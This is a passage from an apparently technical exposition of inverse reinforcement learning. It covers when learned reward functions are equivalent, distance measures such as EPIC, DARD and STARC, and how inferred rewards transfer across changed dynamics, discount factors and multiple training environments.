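Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

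Shaping adds a state's potential, discounted by one step, to the reward when an agent enters the state, and subtracts the full potential when the agent leaves. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 on the motorway, a driver gains 9 by joining it and loses 10 at the next step. Discounted by one step, that loss is worth 9, so the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case in which all states have the same potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

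Shaping makes a reward function hard to interpret. After the change above, R-hat seems to describe a driver who enjoys joining motorways and dislikes being on them, although the driver only wants to get home.

The remaining change is redistribution over next states. It alters the rewards for an action's individual outcomes but preserves their average:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every state s and action a

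If a turn on an icy road leads to one of two places with equal probability, redistribution can add 5 to the reward for one and subtract 5 from the other without changing the turn's expected reward. It can also assign any reward to transitions that never happen. On a road map where each turn leads to exactly one segment, redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible transitions, but almost all conceivable transitions on such a map are impossible.

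Skalse and Abate prove that, for given dynamics and a given discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 400 dimensions, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Shaping and redistribution account for 370 of them, and the ranking of policies depends on the other 30.

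### Agreeing only on the best policy

Two reward functions can also have the same optimal policies but rank all the others differently. Suppose a driver chooses between the same three routes every morning. One reward function gives the routes −30, −40 and −50, the negative of their travel times in minutes, and another gives them −30, −50 and −40. The first route is optimal under both, but a planner that falls short of the optimum could behave quite differently under each.

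Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for this weaker agreement as well. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ when there is some function ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. To build such an R₂, we can pick any numbers we like as the new values of the states, give the old optimal actions exactly enough reward to achieve those values, and give every other action less. How much less is entirely up to us, which is how a reward function can get the best route right and still prefer a collision to a delay.

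### Why Euclidean distance misleads

In practice R-hat will never match R* exactly, even after we allow for harmless changes, so we need a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences in reward over all transitions, can be too large or too small. R and 1,000 × R are far apart but rank all policies identically. If we multiply R by a tiny positive number and by the corresponding negative number, the two resulting reward functions are almost the same but rank all policies in opposite orders.

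An engineer could instead check R-hat against known rewards on a test set, but this covers only situations like those in the test set, and a machine optimising R-hat will reach others. The engineer could also train a policy on R-hat and score it by R*. This takes a lot of compute, and a bad score could come from a wrong reward or from a policy that failed to optimise a good one. Comparing R-hat with R* directly avoids this ambiguity because it involves no training.

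### EPIC and DARD

Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed the first purpose-built measure in 2020, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, starts by replacing each reward function with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions that the engineer chooses. The average reward on leaving a state serves as a potential, and adding it cancels any existing shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over random transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Because shaping has been cancelled and correlation does not depend on scale, neither shaping nor scaling affects the distance.

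EPIC has a regret bound, which Skalse and colleagues extend from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. If R₂ rates one policy at least as highly as another, then switching to it lowers the return under R₁ by at most a constant times the EPIC distance times the Euclidean size of R₁. They object that the size of R₁ includes rewards that the agent can't influence or will never receive, so it can be far larger than the difference in return between the best and worst policies. Suppose that difference is 1, the size of R₁ is 1,000, and the constant is 1. An EPIC distance of 0.01 then gives a bound of 10, which rules nothing out because no switch can lose more than 1. They also show that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment.

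The bound is loose, but it holds for all dynamics at once, which is an advantage for transfer. An engineer who doesn't know which environment R-hat will be used in might reasonably accept it.

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), from Blake Wulfe and colleagues (2022), uses the environment's real dynamics. It standardises R by averaging over the next states that actions lead to, instead of over arbitrary ones. However, Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound for DARD, and impossible transitions can still affect it. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment of three states in which every action moves the agent round the same loop. Two reward functions are zero for every step of the loop and differ only for steps that can't occur. Every policy earns zero under both, but the DARD between them is positive.

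### STARC, step by step

STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances designed to ignore exactly the harmless changes. Computing one takes three steps.

1. Canonicalise. Replace all reward functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution with a single representative. One way to do this is to fix any policy, such as acting at random, work out the value V of each state under it, and set c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]. The average over next states S′ removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping.
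2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its size, unless it is zero everywhere. This removes scaling.
3. Measure. Take the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate use half the Euclidean distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

The driver with three routes faces the same choice every morning, so canonicalising with the random policy just subtracts the average reward. The rewards (−30, −40, −50) become (10, 0, −10), and dividing by this vector's length, about 14.1, gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). Doubling all the rewards, or adding 7 to each, gives the same three numbers, so the distance is 0. The alternative (−30, −50, −40) becomes (0.71, −0.71, 0), at a distance of 0.5. The reward of a driver who wanted the longest possible commute would be at a distance of 1.

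In this example, every reward function that isn't indifferent between the routes maps to a point on a circle, and the distance between two reward functions depends only on the angle between their points. In larger environments, the circle becomes a higher-dimensional sphere. Expected return is linear in reward, so each reward function defines a direction in which policies improve. If two directions are close, a policy that improves a lot along one must also improve somewhat along the other.

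Two properties turn this picture into a guarantee. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R-hat rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J*(π₁) − J*(π₂) ≤ U · (max J* − min J*) · d(R*, R-hat)

The left side is the true reward lost by moving from π₁ to π₂. The bracket on the right is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the loss is measured relative to the largest possible loss. Soundness therefore gives an upper bound on regret, and a small distance is enough to keep regret low.

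A distance is complete if it gives a lower bound on worst-case regret: there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies the same condition and has a regret of at least L · (max J* − min J*) · d(R*, R-hat). The definition also requires a distance of 0 between any two rewards that each give all policies the same value. Completeness means that when the distance is large, the worst-case regret is also large relative to the range of J*.

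With true rewards of (−30, −40, −50) and R-hat at (−30, −50, −40), a coin toss between the first two routes and always taking the third both average −40 under R-hat. Under the true rewards, switching from the coin toss to the third route adds an average of 15 minutes, out of the 20 that separate the best route from the worst. The worst-case loss here is therefore 75% at a distance of 0.5, even though both rewards have the same best route.

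Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. The constants depend on the environment, and the theorems only establish that they exist, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't by itself correspond to any particular percentage of regret.

### How well the distances track regret

The proofs concern the worst case, so Skalse and colleagues also tested how distances relate to regret on average. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, and computed the correlation between each distance and the regret from optimising the wrong reward. EPIC reached 0.778 and DARD 0.782. STARC reached 0.856 with the same Euclidean measure of size, and 0.873 with sums of absolute values. The result for EPIC's standard form depended heavily on the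 size measure, and its correlation fell to 0.052 in one combination.

The improvement is real but modest, and random rewards in random environments may not resemble the errors that learning algorithms make. Large environments are also harder because the distance has to be estimated from samples. On a simulated robot arm, the researchers compared the true reward with four others, and the estimates ranked them in the expected order, with a shaped copy closest and the negated reward furthest away. But the shaped copy's estimated distance was about 0.90 on a scale that ends at 2, when it should have been 0. Such an estimate can help an engineer choose between candidate rewards, but it can't show that one of them is close to the true reward.

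### What each behavioural model identifies

With a way to compare rewards, we can work out how much unlimited data would reveal under each behavioural model.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals a great deal. Define the advantage A*(s, a) as Q*(s, a) minus the highest Q* available in that state, so that it is zero for an optimal action and negative for the rest. The action probabilities determine it completely:

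A*(s, a) = [log π(a | s) − max_b log π(b | s)] / β

In the earlier 80% example with β = 1, this gives option B an advantage of −1.39. Rearranging Bellman's recursion then gives the average reward for each action:

E[R(s, a, s′)] = A*(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The behaviour fixes A* but does not restrict V. Choosing a different V is potential shaping, and dividing the average reward differently among the next states is redistribution. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy behaviour both leave exactly these two freedoms. Neither affects the ranking of policies, so if an algorithm uses either model and the demonstrator follows it, R-hat will be at a STARC distance of 0 from R* in the training environment. An unknown β would also leave the scale of the reward free, which is harmless too.

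Optimal behaviour reveals much less. An observer who sees every optimal action in every state still learns R* only up to changes that preserve the optimal policies, and these changes can reorder all the other policies. With three routes, the observer can see only seven outcomes: one route is best (three cases), two tie for best (three cases), or all three tie. The rewards that make a given route the sole best fill a third of the circle of possible rewards. For instance, (−30, −31, −90) and (−30, −90, −31) produce the same optimal behaviour but are 0.86 apart. Optimal behaviour does determine the whole ranking in special cases, such as a single repeated choice between two actions.

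The reward is even harder to infer if the demonstrator breaks ties out of habit. A driver who always takes the motorway may think the coast road is just as good, and an observer who sees only the motorway trips can't tell. Skalse and Abate show that such data can fail to identify even the set of optimal policies.

A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, because how often they make each mistake shows how bad they think it is. This holds only if the mistakes follow the pattern the method assumes, and people's mistakes often don't.

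### A small change in the dynamics

All of this good news is about the training environment. Redistribution is harmless because it preserves averages, and the averages depend on the dynamics.

Suppose action a leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and action b is worth 0. If the outcomes have rewards of 1 and 1, action a is worth 1. If they have rewards of 101 and −99, action a is also worth 1, so behaviour in this environment cannot distinguish the two reward functions. If the probabilities then shift to 49% and 51%, a is still worth 1 under the first reward function, but under the second it is worth 0.49 × 101 − 0.51 × 99 = −1, so the best action is now b.

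We can make a worth any value v in the new environment, not only −1, and still worth 1 in the old one, by setting the first outcome's reward to 51 − 50v and the second's to 50v − 49. Skalse proves in his 2025 doctoral thesis that wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, we can choose rewards for its outcomes that keep the old average and produce any new one. We can therefore infer nothing from the old behaviour about what that action is worth in the new environment.

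This is why a change at a single state is enough. We can make the new value of one action hugely positive in one reward function and hugely negative in another. After normalising, the rest of each reward is negligible, so the two rewards point in almost opposite directions. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers any behavioural model that is unaffected by redistribution, which includes all three standard ones. If the dynamics differ at all, then for any demonstrated behaviour there are reward functions that fit it equally well but whose STARC distance in the new environment is 1, the maximum, or as close to 1 as we like.

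Two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in one environment and opposite behaviour in another. For example, when an agent on an icy grid tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives 2 for either diagonal step to the right and −1 for the straight one, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. On ice, an attempt to go right is worth 1 on average under both. On dry ground, where the agent moves exactly as it intends, it goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

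The same problem arises on an ordinary road map. While a bridge is open, turning towards it always leads onto the bridge, so the recorded trips give no information about the reward for turning and being stopped by a barrier. If the bridge closes, drivers can encounter that transition, and R-hat may have any value for it. The earlier argument that a reward function "still ranks the remaining routes" after a closure assumed that the reward depends on minutes, tolls and road surface, which is sensible for drivers but doesn't come from the data.

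A reward that depends only on the state and action cannot be redistributed among next states, but it can still include shaping in averaged form, as γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), and this average depends on the training dynamics. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an action has a 50% chance of reaching a state with a potential of 1,000. Shaping then gives the action a bonus of 495, which a later deduction cancels on average. If the chance drops to 40%, the bonus stays at 495 but the average deduction falls to 396, so the action looks 99 better than it should.

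If we could learn R* up to shaping and scaling alone, with no redistribution, R-hat would rank policies correctly under all dynamics, as long as the discount factor stayed the same. Behaviour in one environment can't narrow R* down that far, but data from several environments, or further assumptions about what the reward depends on, sometimes can.

### A small change in the discount factor

Potential shaping depends on the discount factor in the same way. If a state has a potential of 1,000 and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent receives an extra 990 on arrival and loses 1,000 one step later. That loss is worth 990 at the time of arrival, so the two cancel. If we keep the same reward function but use a discount factor of 0.98, the loss is worth only 980. Each arrival then brings a bonus of 10, which may be enough to make the agent visit this state even when going elsewhere would save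 a minute or two. With a discount factor of 0.995, each arrival would bring a penalty of 5.

In general, the leftover is the difference between the two discount factors multiplied by the potential. The original behaviour puts no limit on the potential, so the leftover can outweigh everything the demonstrator cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that any change of discount factor can therefore bring the distance to its maximum of 1 as well, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes. If they don't, the agent never chooses between a reward now and a reward later, so the discount factor is irrelevant.

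This is awkward because nobody observes a demonstrator's discount factor directly. An engineer typically picks a round number such as 0.99 when inferring the reward, and may well pick a different value when training a policy to make learning faster or more stable.

### Worst cases and typical rewards

These theorems show that two very different reward functions can fit the same data. They don't show that an algorithm is likely to choose the wrong one, so they don't imply that transfer will fail. In the first example, nobody would guess 101 and −99, because 1 and 1 fit just as well.

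The theorems rule out a guarantee based on behaviour alone. If two rewards that fit the data are a distance of 1 apart, then by the triangle inequality any R-hat, however it is chosen, must be at least 0.5 from one of them. More data of the same kind doesn't change this.

How much this matters in practice depends on which rewards are plausible. In the example with two outcomes, write the rewards as 1 + k and 1 − k. At 49% and 51%, action a is worth 1 − 0.02k, so the best action flips only if k is greater than 50. Suppose our prior for k is a normal distribution centred on 0. With a standard deviation of 10, the probability of a flip is about 3 in 10 million. With a standard deviation of 50, it is about 16%. A smaller change in the dynamics flips the best action only for more extreme rewards. At 49.9% and 50.1%, k would have to exceed 500. So small changes in the dynamics often do little harm,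 provided that extreme rewards are rare.

The demonstrations can't show whether that condition holds, because every value of k predicts the same behaviour. Any confidence that the reward will transfer therefore comes from the prior, or from a preference for simple rewards built into the algorithm, and an engineer has to justify either one on grounds other than the demonstrations.

A cap on the size of rewards helps, but how much it helps depends on how large one action's advantage is over another. If every outcome has a reward between −10 and 10, the shift from 50% to 49% changes the value of action a by at most 0.2, which could overturn an advantage of 0.1 but not an advantage of 1.

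Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and they sketch a probabilistic version. If the true reward R* is probably simple, the algorithm looks for simple rewards, and the simple rewards that fit the data are all close to one another, then the learned reward R-hat will probably be close to R*. They leave more specific results to future work. The last condition is the hard one, and someone would have to check it for the environments where the machine will be used. "Simple" would also have to be defined in a way that plausibly fits human preferences.

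## Recovering rewards that carry over to new dynamics

A reward recovered from behaviour in one environment isn't guaranteed to work in another, so every transfer method supplements the demonstrations with an assumption about the reward, demonstrations from other environments, data from the new environment, or a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Most tests of these methods use a simulated demonstrator that, unlike people, follows the assumed behavioural model exactly.

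### Rewards that depend only on the state

One option is to assume that the true reward depends on the current state and nothing else. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this assumption, AIRL, for large problems in which nobody knows the dynamics. It borrows the design of a generative adversarial network, where one model produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. In AIRL the samples are an agent's behaviour, and training repeats three steps:

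1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these trajectories from the demonstrator's.
3. Improve the policy, using as its reward the log-odds that the discriminator assigns to "this came from the demonstrator".

The discriminator has a particular form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the current policy's probability of taking the action. If exp(f) is 0.6 and the policy takes the action 20% of the time, D is 0.75. The log-odds simplify to f − log π(a | s), so the policy in step 3 maximises f plus a bonus for randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator can't do better than chance, so D is 1/2 and f must equal the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities.

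That function is the demonstrator's advantage in the training environment, and it makes a poor reward elsewhere. It scores each action by how good the action was in the old maze, so an agent in a new maze still earns most by taking the old path. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h acts as a potential that accounts for the shaping, and g is the reward to keep. If each action has only one possible outcome, the demonstrator's advantage is R*(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s), where V* is the value of each state. This has the same form as f, so g can recover R* and h can recover V*, each up to a constant.

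### When a state-only reward transfers

Fu and colleagues call a recovered reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as R* under every dynamics in some set. They prove two theorems for the case where R* depends only on the state.

The first theorem is that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Suppose action a leads from a central state S to state A, action b leads from S to state B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of 1 for action a and −1 for action b would produce the same behaviour. If the two actions swap destinations, an agent with this second reward keeps taking action a and ends up in B every time.

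The second theorem is a converse. A state-only reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy in training is disentangled for all dynamics if the training environment meets a "decomposability condition". This condition requires every pair of states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if an agent could reach either in one step from the same third state.

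For example, if an agent on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step, it alternates between black and white squares, and the two colours are never linked. A bonus on black squares would not change which policy is best, since every policy collects it on every other step. But in a new environment that lets the agent stand still, the agent may stay on a black square forever to keep collecting the bonus. Letting the agent stand still during training links the colours and makes the bonus detectable.

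The proof works when transitions are deterministic. Two state-only rewards that produce the same policy differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ, and this difference can't depend on the action. If transitions are deterministic, Φ must therefore have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step, and the links between states extend this to all states. If transitions are random, only the average of Φ over next states has to match across actions, so the theorem can fail.

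Suppose a driver dislikes rain, and it rains half the time whatever the driver does. The dislike lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so the demonstrations contain no information about it, even if the state includes the weather and all the states are linked. In a new region where one road stays dry, R-hat may not reflect the difference, or may even assign the wet road a higher reward. The precise requirement is that no potential, other than a constant, has the same expected next value under every action in every state.

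Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the links with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the demonstrator's policy. They argue that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the reward transfers exactly when

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where I is the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. This holds when the demonstrator always ends up circulating in the same set of states, wherever it starts. The rainy road network can satisfy it too, so the condition isn't sufficient either. P averages over the demonstrator's actions, whereas behaviour reveals a reward through the differences between actions.

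Zhang and colleagues also show that their rank condition holds with high probability in large environments whose dynamics can't be observed, assuming the transition matrix P is random and all possible transition probabilities are equally likely. As the number of states grows, P − I then has exactly one singular value at zero and the others close to 1. But in such an environment an agent can jump from any state to any other, which isn't true of a maze or a robot. The researchers also extend the analysis to cases where the locations of some obstacles are known.

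Several researchers had reported that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reinforcement learning algorithms used with AIRL, not to AIRL's design. They recommend recovering the reward with an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's data, because this is more stable. For training in the new environment, they recommend an algorithm that reuses old data, because this is more efficient. They report significantly better transfer with this combination. The first change should improve the recovered reward, R-hat, and the second should help a policy optimise it, so a better final score doesn't by itself show that R-hat improved.

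### AIRL on a moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new dynamics. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour under those dynamics.

In a second experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go round the left side of a wall during training and round the right side during testing. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. The other recovered rewards favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

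The third test changed the agent's body. AIRL learned a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. Trained on the state-only reward, the altered ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling ahead on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, less than half the 315.5 scored by a policy trained directly on the true reward. A policy copied from the healthy ant by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which doesn't recover a reward, scored −58.8.

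The state-only restriction can also reduce accuracy in the original environment. On a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. A likely reason is that the task's standard reward also penalises effort, which depends on the action. Similarly, a state-only reward can't express a driver's dislike of U-turns unless the state records where the car has just come from. Designers can add such details to the state, but each one enlarges the set of states the demonstrations need to cover.

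A reward learned in this way may also distinguish the demonstrations only from the latest policy's behavior. Fu and colleagues observe that the reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy on it from scratch. They reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to agents that choose between longer routines, each with its own state-only reward.

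AIRL needs demonstrations from only one environment, so an engineer can record someone doing a job under ordinary conditions. However, the demonstrators here were policies trained on the true reward. Because the discriminator pushes f towards the demonstrator's action probabilities, a person's habitual mistakes would look like preferences, and the state-only restriction does not separate the two.

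### Why two environments can be enough

Observing the demonstrator in a second environment can help distinguish between rewards that explain the behavior in the first equally well. In the earlier shaping example, a bonus that cancelled out in training made an action look better than it was once the odds of its outcomes changed. If the shaped reward were correct, the demonstrator would take that action more often under the new odds. If the demonstrator doesn't, the observer can reject the shaped reward.

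Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021) and Paul Rolland and colleagues (2022) worked out when a demonstrator's behaviour in several environments is enough to identify the whole reward. According to the summary in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), a maximum-entropy demonstrator's policies in as few as two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

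The reasoning starts from the formula for recovering a reward from action probabilities. For a reward that depends on the state and action, behaviour in the first environment gives

R(s, a) = α log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s′)]

where E₁ averages over next states in that environment and V₁ is the demonstrator's soft value there. The observer knows π₁ but not V₁. The second environment gives the same equation with π₂, V₂ and E₂. Since R(s, a) is the same in both, the observer can set the right-hand sides equal and look for values V₁ and V₂ that satisfy all the resulting equations.

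Counting unknowns and equations suggests why two environments can be enough. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 unknown numbers. The first policy fixes 30 combinations of them and leaves 10 degrees of freedom, one for each state's value. The second policy supplies 30 more equations, which need to remove only 9 of these degrees of freedom because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour.

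Whether it removes them depends on how the environments differ. They differ enough if the equation

γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s)

holds for every state and action only when the potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ are both constant. If it has any other solution, there is a change to the reward that looks like harmless shaping in both environments, and neither policy can reveal it.

Two environments can easily fail this test. If they differ only in the consequences of one action in one state, the second environment removes only one of the 10 freedoms. Closing a single road therefore reveals very little about a driver's preferences elsewhere on the map. And no number of environments will reveal a dislike of rain if the driver can't affect their exposure to it in any of them.

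The test also assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If it does, the observer needs at least as many environments as an action has possible outcomes, and the odds of those outcomes must differ between environments, because the observer can learn at most one average reward per action from each environment.

### Measuring how different two environments are

With finite data, environments that barely pass the test are of little use. When the environments are nearly identical, small errors from limited data can cause large errors in the estimated reward. A surveyor who locates a tower from two lines of sight has the same problem. A small error in one line can move the crossing point 57 times as far when the lines cross at 1 degree as when they cross at a right angle.

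In 2024, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour gave sufficient conditions for a reward learned from demonstrations to transfer to new environments. They measured the angles between the sets of reward changes that different environments leave undetermined. A reward learned in one environment transfers better when the angle to the new environment is small, because both leave nearly the same changes undetermined and whatever the demonstrations failed to reveal hardly matters there. When the reward is learned from two environments, large angles between them help, because demonstrations in one can reveal what demonstrations in the other leave undetermined.

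Villin and colleagues later bounded the loss that further demonstrations can't remove. Their bound is proportional to the squared sine of the largest angle between what can be learned from the training environments and what the new one requires. The squared sine grows from about 0.008 at 5 degrees to 0.25 at 30 degrees. Transfer to a slightly different environment may therefore work quite well in practice, provided the reward weights have a known limit on their size. Without such a limit, the earlier worst-case results still apply, and the error can be large even when the angle is tiny.

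### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

When demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to collect them in the environments that reveal the most about the reward. Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis proposed this in 2024 and called it environment design. Their algorithm searches for dynamics under which the current reward estimate is likely to do worst, and the expert gives the next demonstration there. In their experiments, it learned rewards that transferred better, from fewer demonstrations, than choosing environments at random, but they gave no theoretical guarantee.

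Villin and colleagues supply one for a restricted setting. The learner has a fixed list of environments and knows their dynamics. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known level of randomness. The algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, it goes through the environments in turn and collects demonstrations in each.
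2. In the active phase, it fits the reward weights to all the data so far and scores every environment by how much it could still reveal. It requests the next demonstration in the environment with the highest score, refits the weights, and repeats.

An environment scores highly when the demonstrator's best policy there is sensitive to combinations of reward weights that the earlier data left uncertain. If a small change in a weight would noticeably change the best policy, a few demonstrations in that environment will be enough to estimate the weight accurately, but if the change would not affect the policy, no number of demonstrations there will help.

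The same score also limits the regret in each environment, here measured with the entropy bonus included. After the warm-up, the worst regret across the list is, with high probability, at most of order

d* · d / (n · m)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of rounds, m the number of trajectories per round, and d the number of independent dimensions of the reward that the environments can reveal together. The remaining factor, d*, compares the noise in the demonstrations with the information they carry. Ten times as many rounds therefore cut the bound by about a factor of ten. The bound falls this quickly because a small error in the weights causes a loss proportional to its square, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to the amount of data.

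The number of environments on the list affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For an algorithm that cycles through the list, the analysis guarantees only a bound in which the number of environments replaces d. With 1,000 simulator settings and a 20-dimensional reward, that bound is 50 times larger. The guarantee for active selection holds only if the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds, and it also limits how many trajectories per round are worth collecting.

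Villin and colleagues prove a similar bound for an environment outside the list, with an extra term for features of the reward that matter there but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations don't shrink this term. It would include a driver's dislike of rain, for example, if the driver couldn't control the weather in any listed environment.

### Active selection in random environments and mazes

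Villin and colleagues tested their algorithm on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method collected 100 trajectories from a list of 10 environments, and the researchers measured its worst regret over 1,000 unseen ones. The environments in the first list all differed from each other to a similar degree, while the second list mixed similar and very different ones. The figures below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

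| Method | Evenly varied list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly varied list, most of the improvement came from simply using several environments, and choosing them cleverly added little. The choice mattered much more on the mixed list, where the algorithm concentrated on environments that resembled many of the others and on one that resembled none.

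The last two rows don't fit the usual argument for inferring rewards. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, copying the demonstrator's actions transferred better than inferring a reward and planning with it. A reward transfers better than a policy only if the data, or some further assumption, determines the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment.

The researchers also ran the methods on 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. Active selection without the warm-up needed 20 trajectories to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100, but the guarantee doesn't cover this version. The version with the warm-up, which it does cover, caught up with the one without after about 60 trajectories. The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward, so the researchers simply set it to a third of the budget.

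The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A maximum-entropy demonstrator in an open but unsolvable maze wanders at random, which reveals that all the squares it can reach are equally good. A person in the same maze might instead look for a hidden exit or give up. The most informative environments for the algorithm may therefore be those where its model of human behavior is least accurate.

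Villin and colleagues allow for some imperfection. If the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment fits a single reward close to the true one, the bound grows in proportion to the demonstrator's regret. This case includes misjudging how random the demonstrator is, where the extra loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 10% error in the randomness parameter contributes a factor of 0.01 and a 50% error a factor of 0.25. But people's mistakes tend to depend on the situation. Someone who plans only one step ahead does well in an open field and badly in a maze, and there may be no single reward that explains both.

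### Observing people under varied dynamics

Algorithms that compare environments assume that a demonstrator can act in all of them with the same objective. This is easy for a program, and Villin and colleagues give examples of when it might be practical for people. A robotics laboratory can change the mass or friction of the objects that a human operator moves, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions. Their algorithm can also choose all the environments before the first demonstration, which would help when an expert is available for only one afternoon, but the guarantee is then looser.

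Ordinary life also provides some variation. Roads close, snow falls and shops change their opening hours, and a company with years of trip records could compare a commuter's trips before and after such a change. But these changes often affect what people want as well as what their actions achieve. On a snowy day, a driver may worry less about arriving late because everyone else will be late too. An algorithm that assumes a constant reward would attribute the calmer driving to the roads.

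People also need time to learn new dynamics. A driver's first trip on ice shows inexperience more than preference. An experienced driver could use a simulator instead, but may drive differently there because nobody can get hurt. Combining data from different people in different cities avoids both problems but requires them to share a reward. That assumption may not hold, since Google's separate regional models lost accuracy when its engineers applied them to other regions.

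Controlled variation is realistic for narrow tasks that take minutes and do little damage when they go wrong. It is much less realistic for the objectives that matter most in ambitious value learning, because nobody can rerun a career, a marriage or an election under different dynamics to see which choices change.

### Using data from the new environment

Sometimes an engineer has data from the environment where a machine will work, but expert demonstrations only from elsewhere. For instance, a hospital may have thousands of records of its ordinary care and a few expert demonstrations from somewhere else. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how best to combine the two. The records from the new environment can come from any policy, good or bad, because they are used only to learn the effects of actions.

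The obvious procedure first recovers a reward from the demonstrations, then plans in the new environment as if that reward were correct. In practice, the first step never fits perfectly, and the estimated values violate the original environment's Bellman equation by some amount, called the residual. The second step then treats this error as part of what the demonstrator wanted.

Hao and colleagues propose solving both problems together. In their coupled method, the equation for the new environment contains a correction for the residual in the old one, and the two effects cancel to first order. Roughly, a residual of 0.1 affects the sequential answer in proportion to 0.1, and the coupled answer in proportion to its square, 0.01. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment still affect both methods. The coupled method also has to solve a larger problem, so it won't be better on every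 dataset.

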